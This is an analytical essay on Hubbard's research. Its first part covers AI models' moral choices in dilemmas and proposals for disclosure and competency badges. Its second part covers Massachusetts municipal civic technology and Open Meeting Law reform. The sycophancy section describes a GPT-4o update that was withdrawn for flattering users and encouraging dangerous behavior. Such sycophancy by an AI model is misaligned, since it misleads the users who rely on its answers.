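Position probably doesn't explain everything, though. Hubbard's scale had a midpoint, and the models used it often for the two jobs but rarely for the tragic trade-offs. The effect of position also varies between tests. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, and swapping the patients' positions made no clear difference to their priorities. The models in Hubbard's study probably did lean toward immediate human safety, but repeating the test with the options swapped would have been an easy way to find out how strongly.

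### What newer models do

Kidd pointed out in the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* that all four models are out of date. No study here repeats the Zurich dilemmas on the models' successors, but several from 2026 test newer models on similar choices. These studies support one half of Hubbard's claim better than the other.

The studies support the part of the claim about uniformity. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues gave ten dilemmas to 27 models and 1,649 American adults. Each dilemma set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. They presented every dilemma in both orders, counted only answers that stayed the same, and kept the 23 models that were consistent enough. None of the 23 put autonomy or helpfulness first, while 37% of the people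 did. By the study's more cautious estimate, the models' priorities covered about 2% of the range of people's priorities. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models made almost identical choices across 3,000 everyday dilemmas. These results fit the concern in Hubbard and colleagues' paper that users may unknowingly follow principles they don't share.

The weaker half of the claim is that models choose by a fixed ranking of values. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on five newer models, including GPT-5.2, in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They showed each model pairs of wrongs, such as a betrayal and an act of physical harm, and asked which was worse. If a model with a fixed ranking judges harm worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than betrayal, it must also judge harm worse than betrayal.

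In 36 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets of such choices, the answers fit a single ranking at least loosely, but in only eight did the model follow one firmly. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged everything, four of the five models seemed to share a hierarchy with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, but the averaging had created much of that order. Hubbard's 86.67% is also a pooled figure, from four models and two dilemmas, so the answers behind it could be unstable in the same way.

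Wasson and colleagues took each answer before the model had done any reasoning, and models that reason first may be more consistent. Their results also give Hubbard some support, since physical harm was among the two worst wrongs in 28 of the 36 cases where a ranking appeared. A strong but inconsistent aversion to physical harm would explain the results of both studies without any complete ranking of values.

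Other tests suggest that models' priorities depend on the question. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models. Four put security first, and four put universalism first, meaning the welfare of all people and of nature. A choice between worker safety and reducing pollution roughly sets those two values against each other, so newer models might well disagree on it. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) used dilemmas from online advice forums and found that models favored exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed the details of dilemmas and found that nearly all of 22 models shifted their judgments. That doesn't fit well with the "rigid and fairly narrow moral code" that Hubbard and colleagues suggest.

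The charge of incoherence also applies to people. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, models' stated values had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values behind their choices, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for the 47 people in the study was 0.41. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu were a little more careful in the journal version of their paper, which added the word "potentially" when it described the gap between reported difficulty and decisiveness as "potentially undermining trustworthiness".

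### Disclosure, refusal and badges

Hubbard and colleagues want AI products to disclose more about the moral reasoning behind an answer, including the weight given to each value. But a model's account of how it weighs values would be another self-report, and their study gives reason not to trust those. A model could write a paragraph about balancing safety and the environment and then choose safety anyway. Developers would do better to publish how a model chose across many dilemmas, with the options presented in both orders. Users could then see, for example, that it chose worker safety nine times out of ten.

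Their second proposal is for the model to warn users when a question is morally ambiguous instead of recommending an action. They call this "a simple fix", but someone deciding whether to quit a job to care for a parent already knows that the choice is hard and still has to make it. Somebody would also have to decide which questions are ambiguous enough for a warning, and people with different values would choose different ones.

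Hubbard was more flexible in a 2026 interview, the Ash Center's *Q & A*. She said AI should sometimes refuse moral questions, and should at least recognize when it can't truly advise. If it does answer, she said, it should explain the trade-offs instead of presenting itself as neutral. She wants AI to help people think through other perspectives and to "augment human moral reasoning, not replace it". *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a similar view, that such systems should encourage reflection and leave the verdict to the user.

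Some newer models already ask for clarification instead of answering or refusing. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 60 of 100 requests that involved a conflict of values, while GPT-5 complied fully on 93. A model can also question the choice itself, as a real CEO probably would by asking whether the budget could pay for part of both plans. When *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added compromise options to moral dilemmas, people and most models chose the compromise most often.

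The third proposal is to replace single benchmark scores with competency badges. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Hubbard and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks mostly measure cognitive skills and that the industry can game them, yet the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in regulation. A model would instead earn separate badges for general abilities, such as moral sensitivity, and a hospital or court could require certain badges before using it. Separate badges would be more informative than one score because a model can be strong in expertise and weak in coherence.

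But a badge is only useful if the ability carries over from the test to new situations, and Wasson and colleagues' work gives reason to doubt that. A model might earn a badge with the options in one order and lose it with the order reversed. Companies could train models to pass badge tests as easily as they train them to pass benchmarks, particularly if the dilemmas are public. Every badge would also need an expiry date because models change quickly; these four were outdated within about a year. Hubbard and colleagues don't explain who would award badges, who would pay for the testing, or what score would be good enough.

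### Sycophancy and the public's power

In the interview, Hubbard said people turn to AI for moral guidance because it is always available and gives "an illusion of privacy and objectivity". She also called today's models "quite sycophantic", meaning they often tell users what they want to hear. Her example was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after users complained that it was too agreeable and encouraged dangerous behavior.

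Her experiment provides no evidence on sycophancy, because it had no user with an opinion for the models to flatter. A model with a fixed ranking would give everyone the same answer, while a sycophantic one would change its answer to suit each user. The same model could do both in different situations, but the remedies conflict. Hubbard and colleagues suggest that a model might ask about users' values and draw on them before it answers. That would reduce the risk of imposing someone else's values, but it would also make it easier for the model to tell users that what they already believe is right.

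Hubbard said she wished people understood that they don't have to accept whatever AI companies decide. She said the public already has some power through "regulation, litigation, and demanding better", which fits her wider case for shared control of AI. The GPT-4o episode supports her, since complaints got the update withdrawn within days. But those users were objecting to something nearly everyone disliked, whereas the public is divided on which values should come first. Safety was the most popular first choice in the survey by Mitic and colleagues, but only 32.6% of people chose it. Public pressure could force companies to reveal their models' values or offer a wider range of them, but it couldn't produce one ranking that most people would accept.

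## Digital tools and local democracy in Massachusetts

Since 2025, much of Hubbard's work has been about the websites, meeting software and social media accounts of Massachusetts towns. She and her colleagues call these digital civic infrastructure, meaning digital tools that help residents take part in public life and help governments listen, decide and deliver services. Like the ownership of AI, the subject raises the question of who controls the technology, because a few companies supply most of the towns' software.

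In *A Framework for Digital Civic Infrastructure*, published by the Ash Center in October 2025, Hubbard and Cynthia Garcia, a research assistant to Allen, propose that governments provide basic platforms and data for independent developers to build on. They sort tools by three functions, Connect, Learn and Act, a scheme that Partners In Democracy adapted from work by New_Public. FindIt Cambridge, a directory of local services and events, connects people. MetroBoston DataCommon, with 473 datasets, helps them learn about their communities. MAPLE lets them act by submitting testimony on state bills and reading what others submitted. Residents could not easily read others' testimony before MAPLE, because the Massachusetts legislature has no legal duty to publish the written testimony it receives.

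The scheme describes a tool's purpose but not how well it works. Garcia and Hubbard mention that FindIt has nearly 60,000 users, equal to half the population of Cambridge, but website visitors may live elsewhere and may never join anything.

Later that month, the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation and Harvard's Bloomberg Center for Cities held a workshop for technologists, researchers and officials, where the lab presented early findings from its study of Massachusetts. According to the lab's *Digital Civic Infrastructure for Massachusetts Workshop*, participants advised starting with the people who have a problem and then looking for a tool. They also wanted decision-makers to commit to responding to whatever the public told them. Their main warning was that civic tools are easier to launch than to keep running.

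### A study of 58 municipalities

Hubbard published the full study, *The Landscape of Digital Civic Infrastructure in Massachusetts*, in 2026 with Summer Sun, Darshan Goux, Neil Miller, David Riveros García and Allen. They compare representative government to a spinal cord with three parts. Residents express their views, decision-makers turn those views into policy, and the government carries the policy out, with courts to review it. The parts and the connections between them all have to work. For example, residents might complain in a Facebook group about a dangerous crossing. If the select board (the elected board that runs most towns) never sees the complaints, the town may spend its road budget elsewhere, even though the residents spoke up and the road crew did its job.

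Connect-Learn-Act covers only the first part, public voice, and guided what the researchers looked for. Between May and October 2025, they audited 58 of the state's 351 municipalities, checking websites, social media, local news and public meetings. They also interviewed 32 municipal and state leaders.

The team chose the 58 municipalities for variety of region and size, not at random, so the percentages can't be generalized to the other 293. The leaders volunteered for interviews, so they were probably more enthusiastic about technology than most leaders. The audits recorded whether a tool existed, but not how many people used it or what they did with it.

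Participation in local government is low. In 260 Massachusetts towns, any voter can attend town meeting and vote on budgets and bylaws. Yet in six towns that the League of Women Voters studied over 20 years, median attendance was below 6% of registered voters. A 2020 survey found that most attendees had also attended the previous five meetings. They were more likely than other residents to be older, white and married, and to own their homes.

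### What the towns had

Ninety-eight percent of the websites in the study took online payments. Information about how municipalities spend that money was much harder to use. Over 83% of budgets were PDFs, usually large spreadsheets that are hard to read. Nearly a quarter of the PDFs of meeting minutes were not searchable, and 43% of municipalities took public records requests only by email. Hubbard and colleagues attribute the contrast to design priorities. Money probably explains some of it too, since online payment saves staff time, unlike making a budget clearer.

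Over 86% of municipalities posted recordings of their meetings, but fewer than half let people speak or otherwise take part remotely. Many meeting rooms lack the equipment, and small towns often have nobody to fix it when it fails. In Lexington, by contrast, elected town meeting members meet on Zoom and use a portal built by Joe Pato, a member of the select board, to ask to speak, mark themselves as for, against or asking a question, watch the queue, and vote. Hubbard and colleagues write that the portal has helped break down barriers to participation, but they give no attendance figures from before and after its introduction.

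Three of the 58 municipalities had an AI chatbot on their websites. Staff can see what residents ask the chatbot and add information that the site lacks. Elsewhere, officials used AI to translate documents and draft minutes, and some town managers used ChatGPT for summaries and emails. The researchers didn't test whether the chatbots answered correctly, which matters if a resident relies on one for a permit deadline.

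The team found few tools to help officials make decisions. One leader pointed to several large stacks of paper on the desk. Most public consultation was through one-off surveys, and several leaders admitted they struggled to use the answers or show residents what had come of them. Adding more ways to comment could make this worse by giving the same officials more to read. Cambridge has a more direct method, participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend $1 million of the city's budget.

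The study does not test whether any of these tools raises participation or trust. Some of its success stories also have simpler explanations. Arlington runs a six-week evening course on town government, and 31 of its 93 graduates report being active in local government, but people who sign up for such a course were probably already inclined to get involved. Hubbard and colleagues also cite Michigan research in which better broadband was associated with higher turnout among urban residents and lower turnout among rural ones, so more technology does not necessarily mean more democracy.

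### The software companies

CivicPlus, Granicus, OpenGov and Tyler Technologies dominate the market for municipal software. CivicPlus runs 85% of the websites in the study and Granicus another 10%. OpenGov supplies 57% of the systems for permits and licenses. These companies often buy smaller ones and keep the old brand names, so a town may not realize that several of its products have the same owner.

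Leaving a software vendor is expensive because the town must move its data and retrain its staff. Shrewsbury's technology budget rose by $166,300 (12.64%) in a year, mainly because of software renewals. Several town managers decided against opening accounts on Bluesky or Threads because towns have to keep records of their posts and their archiving software didn't cover those networks. The state negotiates contracts for laptops and other equipment, but not for municipal websites or permit systems, so each town usually negotiates those on its own.

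Eight towns north of Boston share IT systems and purchasing through the North Shore IT Collaborative. Danvers, the largest and best funded, buys security software for the group and manages many of the shared systems. Its chief information officer says each member pays about 25% less than it would alone. The collaborative is the study's closest example of the shared ownership Hubbard wants for AI, although Danvers has a much larger role than the other towns.

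### A budget portal built with AI

Austin Cyganiewicz, the town manager of Sutton and formerly of Rutland, found a cheaper way to replace budget PDFs. Rutland often had no consistently posted budget, and the format changed from year to year, which made trends hard to follow. Departments began the budget process by mailing completed paper forms to his office.

He looked at commercial budget portals first. A grant might have covered the setup, but the town would have had to pay the subscription every year, and some companies sold the budget tool only with other modules. So he built portals for both towns with AI tools and published the code. Rutland's portal shows revenue, spending, reserves and capital projects, compares the town with similar ones nearby, and forecasts the next five years from assumptions about property taxes, state aid and the town budget.

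An invented example shows why residents need to see those assumptions. Suppose a town takes in and spends $30 million this year, and its revenue grows by 3% a year. If costs grow by 4% a year, the town will be about $1.7 million short in five years, and if they grow by 5%, it will be about $3.5 million short. One extra percentage point of cost growth roughly doubles the gap, but a resident with only this year's PDF would see a balanced budget.

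Cyganiewicz considers the portals nearly free, but that doesn't count his time. They also depend heavily on him. Other developers can update the Sutton portal because its code is open, but someone has to do so and check the numbers each year. Most towns don't have a manager who builds software, so copying the Sutton portal would be easier than asking each town to make its own. The study doesn't report how many residents use either portal.

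Hubbard and colleagues recommend that developers make more open-source tools like this one and start with basic needs such as searchable minutes. They ask towns to begin with small experiments, share services with their neighbors, and tell residents what happened to their suggestions. They want the state to pay for regional partnerships, widen its technology grants to include civic tools, and help towns negotiate with vendors. Contracts would have to let a town export its data in a usable format and require the vendor to disclose its owners. The export rule looks the most useful, because it would make it easier to leave a vendor and so give the town more bargaining power at every renewal. They also want researchers to agree on how to measure whether civic tools work, which this study could not do.

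### How a Facebook comment can break the law

Facebook was the most widely used platform in the study. All 58 municipalities had a Facebook group run by residents, and 97% had an official page. But many officials avoid the residents' groups for fear of breaking the state's Open Meeting Law. (Many also complained that Facebook's algorithm hides official posts, which the researchers did not measure.)

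The Massachusetts Open Meeting Law requires local boards to announce meetings at least 48 hours ahead, not counting weekends and holidays, hold them in public and keep minutes. Members can't deliberate anywhere else. Deliberation means any spoken or written communication, in any medium, among a quorum of the board about business within its authority. A quorum is normally a simple majority, so three members are enough on a board of five. Suppose a resident posts in the town's Facebook group about closing a street to cars. One member of a five-person board comments that she opposes the idea, a second agrees, and a third says he would vote against it. A majority of the board may now have debated the closure with no notice, agenda or minutes.

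The limits are even tighter for small committees. The lab's guide for officials, the *Massachusetts Municipal Leader Guide* (2026), gives the example of a three-member subcommittee on which Bob and Sally make a majority. If Bob posts his opinion on a pending issue and tags Sally, he breaks the law even if she sees the post and never answers. If he doesn't tag her but she comments in support, they have probably still broken it, although Bob never meant to talk to her. Deleting the post afterward doesn't help. Kenneth Woodland, a municipal lawyer and former city councilor, wrote the guide alone, and Hubbard appears in the acknowledgments.

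The Attorney General's Office, which enforces the law, has been more lenient than these examples suggest. It considers whom a post was meant for, and it is more concerned about small closed groups than large public ones. Woodland collects eight of its rulings that involve social media. Six found no violation, and he quotes the other two only for their warnings. An official who answers a resident's question in a large town group is therefore fairly safe if no colleagues join in. Officials who avoid such groups are more cautious than they need to be, but their caution is understandable because it isn't clear exactly what the law allows.

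### The proposed reforms

In August 2026, Woodland, Harvard law student Rishab Ramamurthy and Hubbard proposed 17 changes in law, guidance and practice in their *Massachusetts Open Meeting Law Policy Brief*. They asked the Attorney General's Office for specific guidance and regular training on social media, and they asked the legislature to rewrite two definitions. A post aimed at the general public would no longer count as deliberation if no fellow member replied. A majority of members seeing a post would not count as a meeting if they didn't reply.

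Other proposals go further. One is a safe harbor, under which a social media post made in good faith would not violate the law. Another is for the legislature to explore requiring proof of intent for any violation.

Looser rules might let officials settle matters among themselves and then hold a meeting for show. Residents already had complaints of this kind before the brief came out. Lee (2026), in *Frustrations Surface at State Review of Open Meeting Law*, reported on a state commission's June meeting, where residents called the existing penalties a "slap on the wrist". One newsletter publisher said it pained her to see bills that would make the law more restrictive for the public. The state's Division of Open Government received notice of 703 complaints in 2025, reviewed 395, and found violations in 56% of those reviewed. Illegal deliberation was among the most common violations.

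The lab has not answered these critics directly, but the brief addresses the general worry. It argues that the law should change without weakening transparency, and that unclear rules already harm the public by keeping officials out of conversations with residents. The brief's main safeguard is the ban on replies. Under the new definitions, the three board members in the street example would still be breaking the law.

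That is a good answer for the two definitions, but the ban would still let three members post their positions separately and read one another's posts, as long as they never replied. They would then know how the vote would go, though the public could read the posts too. The safe harbor is riskier because it has no rule about replies and good faith is hard to disprove. The intent requirement is the weakest proposal. In 2025 the state found violations in roughly 220 complaints but identified only six intentional violations, with fines totaling $1,350. If the new test resembled the current one, nearly all of those violations would no longer be recorded as violations, including many that had nothing to do with social media. The legislature could adopt the definitions without the other two proposals.

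### Remote meetings and the law so far

The reforms to the social media rules do not appear to have become law. The latest change concerned remote meetings, which Massachusetts first allowed as an emergency measure during the pandemic. In March 2025 the state extended the temporary rules to June 30, 2027, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *The Open Meeting Law*. (The lab's brief gives the date as 2028, which is wrong, while Woodland's guide has the right one.)

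Two bills would replace the temporary rules. Governor Maura Healey's Municipal Empowerment Act would permanently allow remote and hybrid meetings but leave each board to decide whether to offer them. A bill from Representative Antonio Cabral would require boards to offer both remote and in-person access. The ACLU's *TELL LAWMAKERS* supports making remote access routine and credits it with a dramatic increase in participation. Small towns object that they lack the staff and equipment.

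Woodland and colleagues back the governor's bill, which puts them closer to the towns than to the ACLU. They also want more funding and a rule that any remote or hybrid meeting must let the public comment. Without the funding, a town that can afford only a one-way broadcast might respond to that rule by ending remote access.

Cabral warned in June that it might be hard to pass anything before the temporary rules expire. In November, *Legislators continue negotiations on several key bills* (Ouellette, 2026) reported that lawmakers had until January 5, 2027, to settle a dozen bills. The three it listed as most important to cities and towns dealt with economic development, the environment and energy costs.

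### Cable television and meeting coverage

Hubbard and Woodland also signed *The Hidden Cost of Cord-Cutting*, a commentary on local cable channels from the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. Massachusetts has more than 250 of these channels, and they are a main source of town meeting coverage. They often pay for the equipment for hybrid meetings too. Most of their money comes from cable companies, which pass the cost on to subscribers. Cable subscriptions in the state fell from about 2.19 million in 2013 to just over 1 million in December 2025.

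Cable companies pay each municipality 50 cents per subscriber a year, and a town can also negotiate up to 5% of the company's local revenue for its channels. The lost subscribers account for less than $600,000 a year in 50-cent fees statewide. The revenue share matters far more, because a household that spends $1,200 a year on cable could bring in up to $60 for the local channel.

Hubbard and Woodland suggest passing new laws to collect similar fees from streaming services, reversing a 2019 federal decision that let cable companies deduct non-cash support from what they owe, and funding community media directly with public money. Attempts to collect streaming fees under existing laws have mostly failed in court because streaming companies don't own cables or other equipment along public roads. Direct funding is simpler, and Vermont has put money for community media in its state budget. But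 a channel that depends on politicians for its budget may be less willing to embarrass them, so its funding would need some protection from the officials it covers.

### Her record on state AI policy

Hubbard's state-level work is mainly about civic technology. The lab's *Technology & Democracy* page lists nothing by her on how states should regulate AI companies, and her broader AI proposals have mostly been for the federal government. The lab also published a brief on what the 2026 midterm elections mean for technology policy, but it lists no author for the brief, so it should not count as her work.

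Her work comes closest to state AI policy in the Open Meeting Law brief. Woodland and colleagues want the Attorney General's Office to say whether AI-written minutes satisfy the law and how much human review they need. The request is practical because inaccurate or incomplete minutes were another of the most common violations in 2025. They also suggest that towns adopt their own AI policies and that the state help towns buy AI tools.

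Their most contentious AI proposal would deny AI systems any right to participate in public meetings. It draws on a California effort to stop automated messages from flooding public comment. By their own account, Massachusetts law gives people a right to watch meetings but not to speak, so the exclusion would do little unless the state also adopted their rule on public comment. The exclusion also wouldn't stop one person from using AI to write a hundred comments, each for a different real resident to submit. A town clerk would have no reliable way to tell those from comments that residents wrote themselves.
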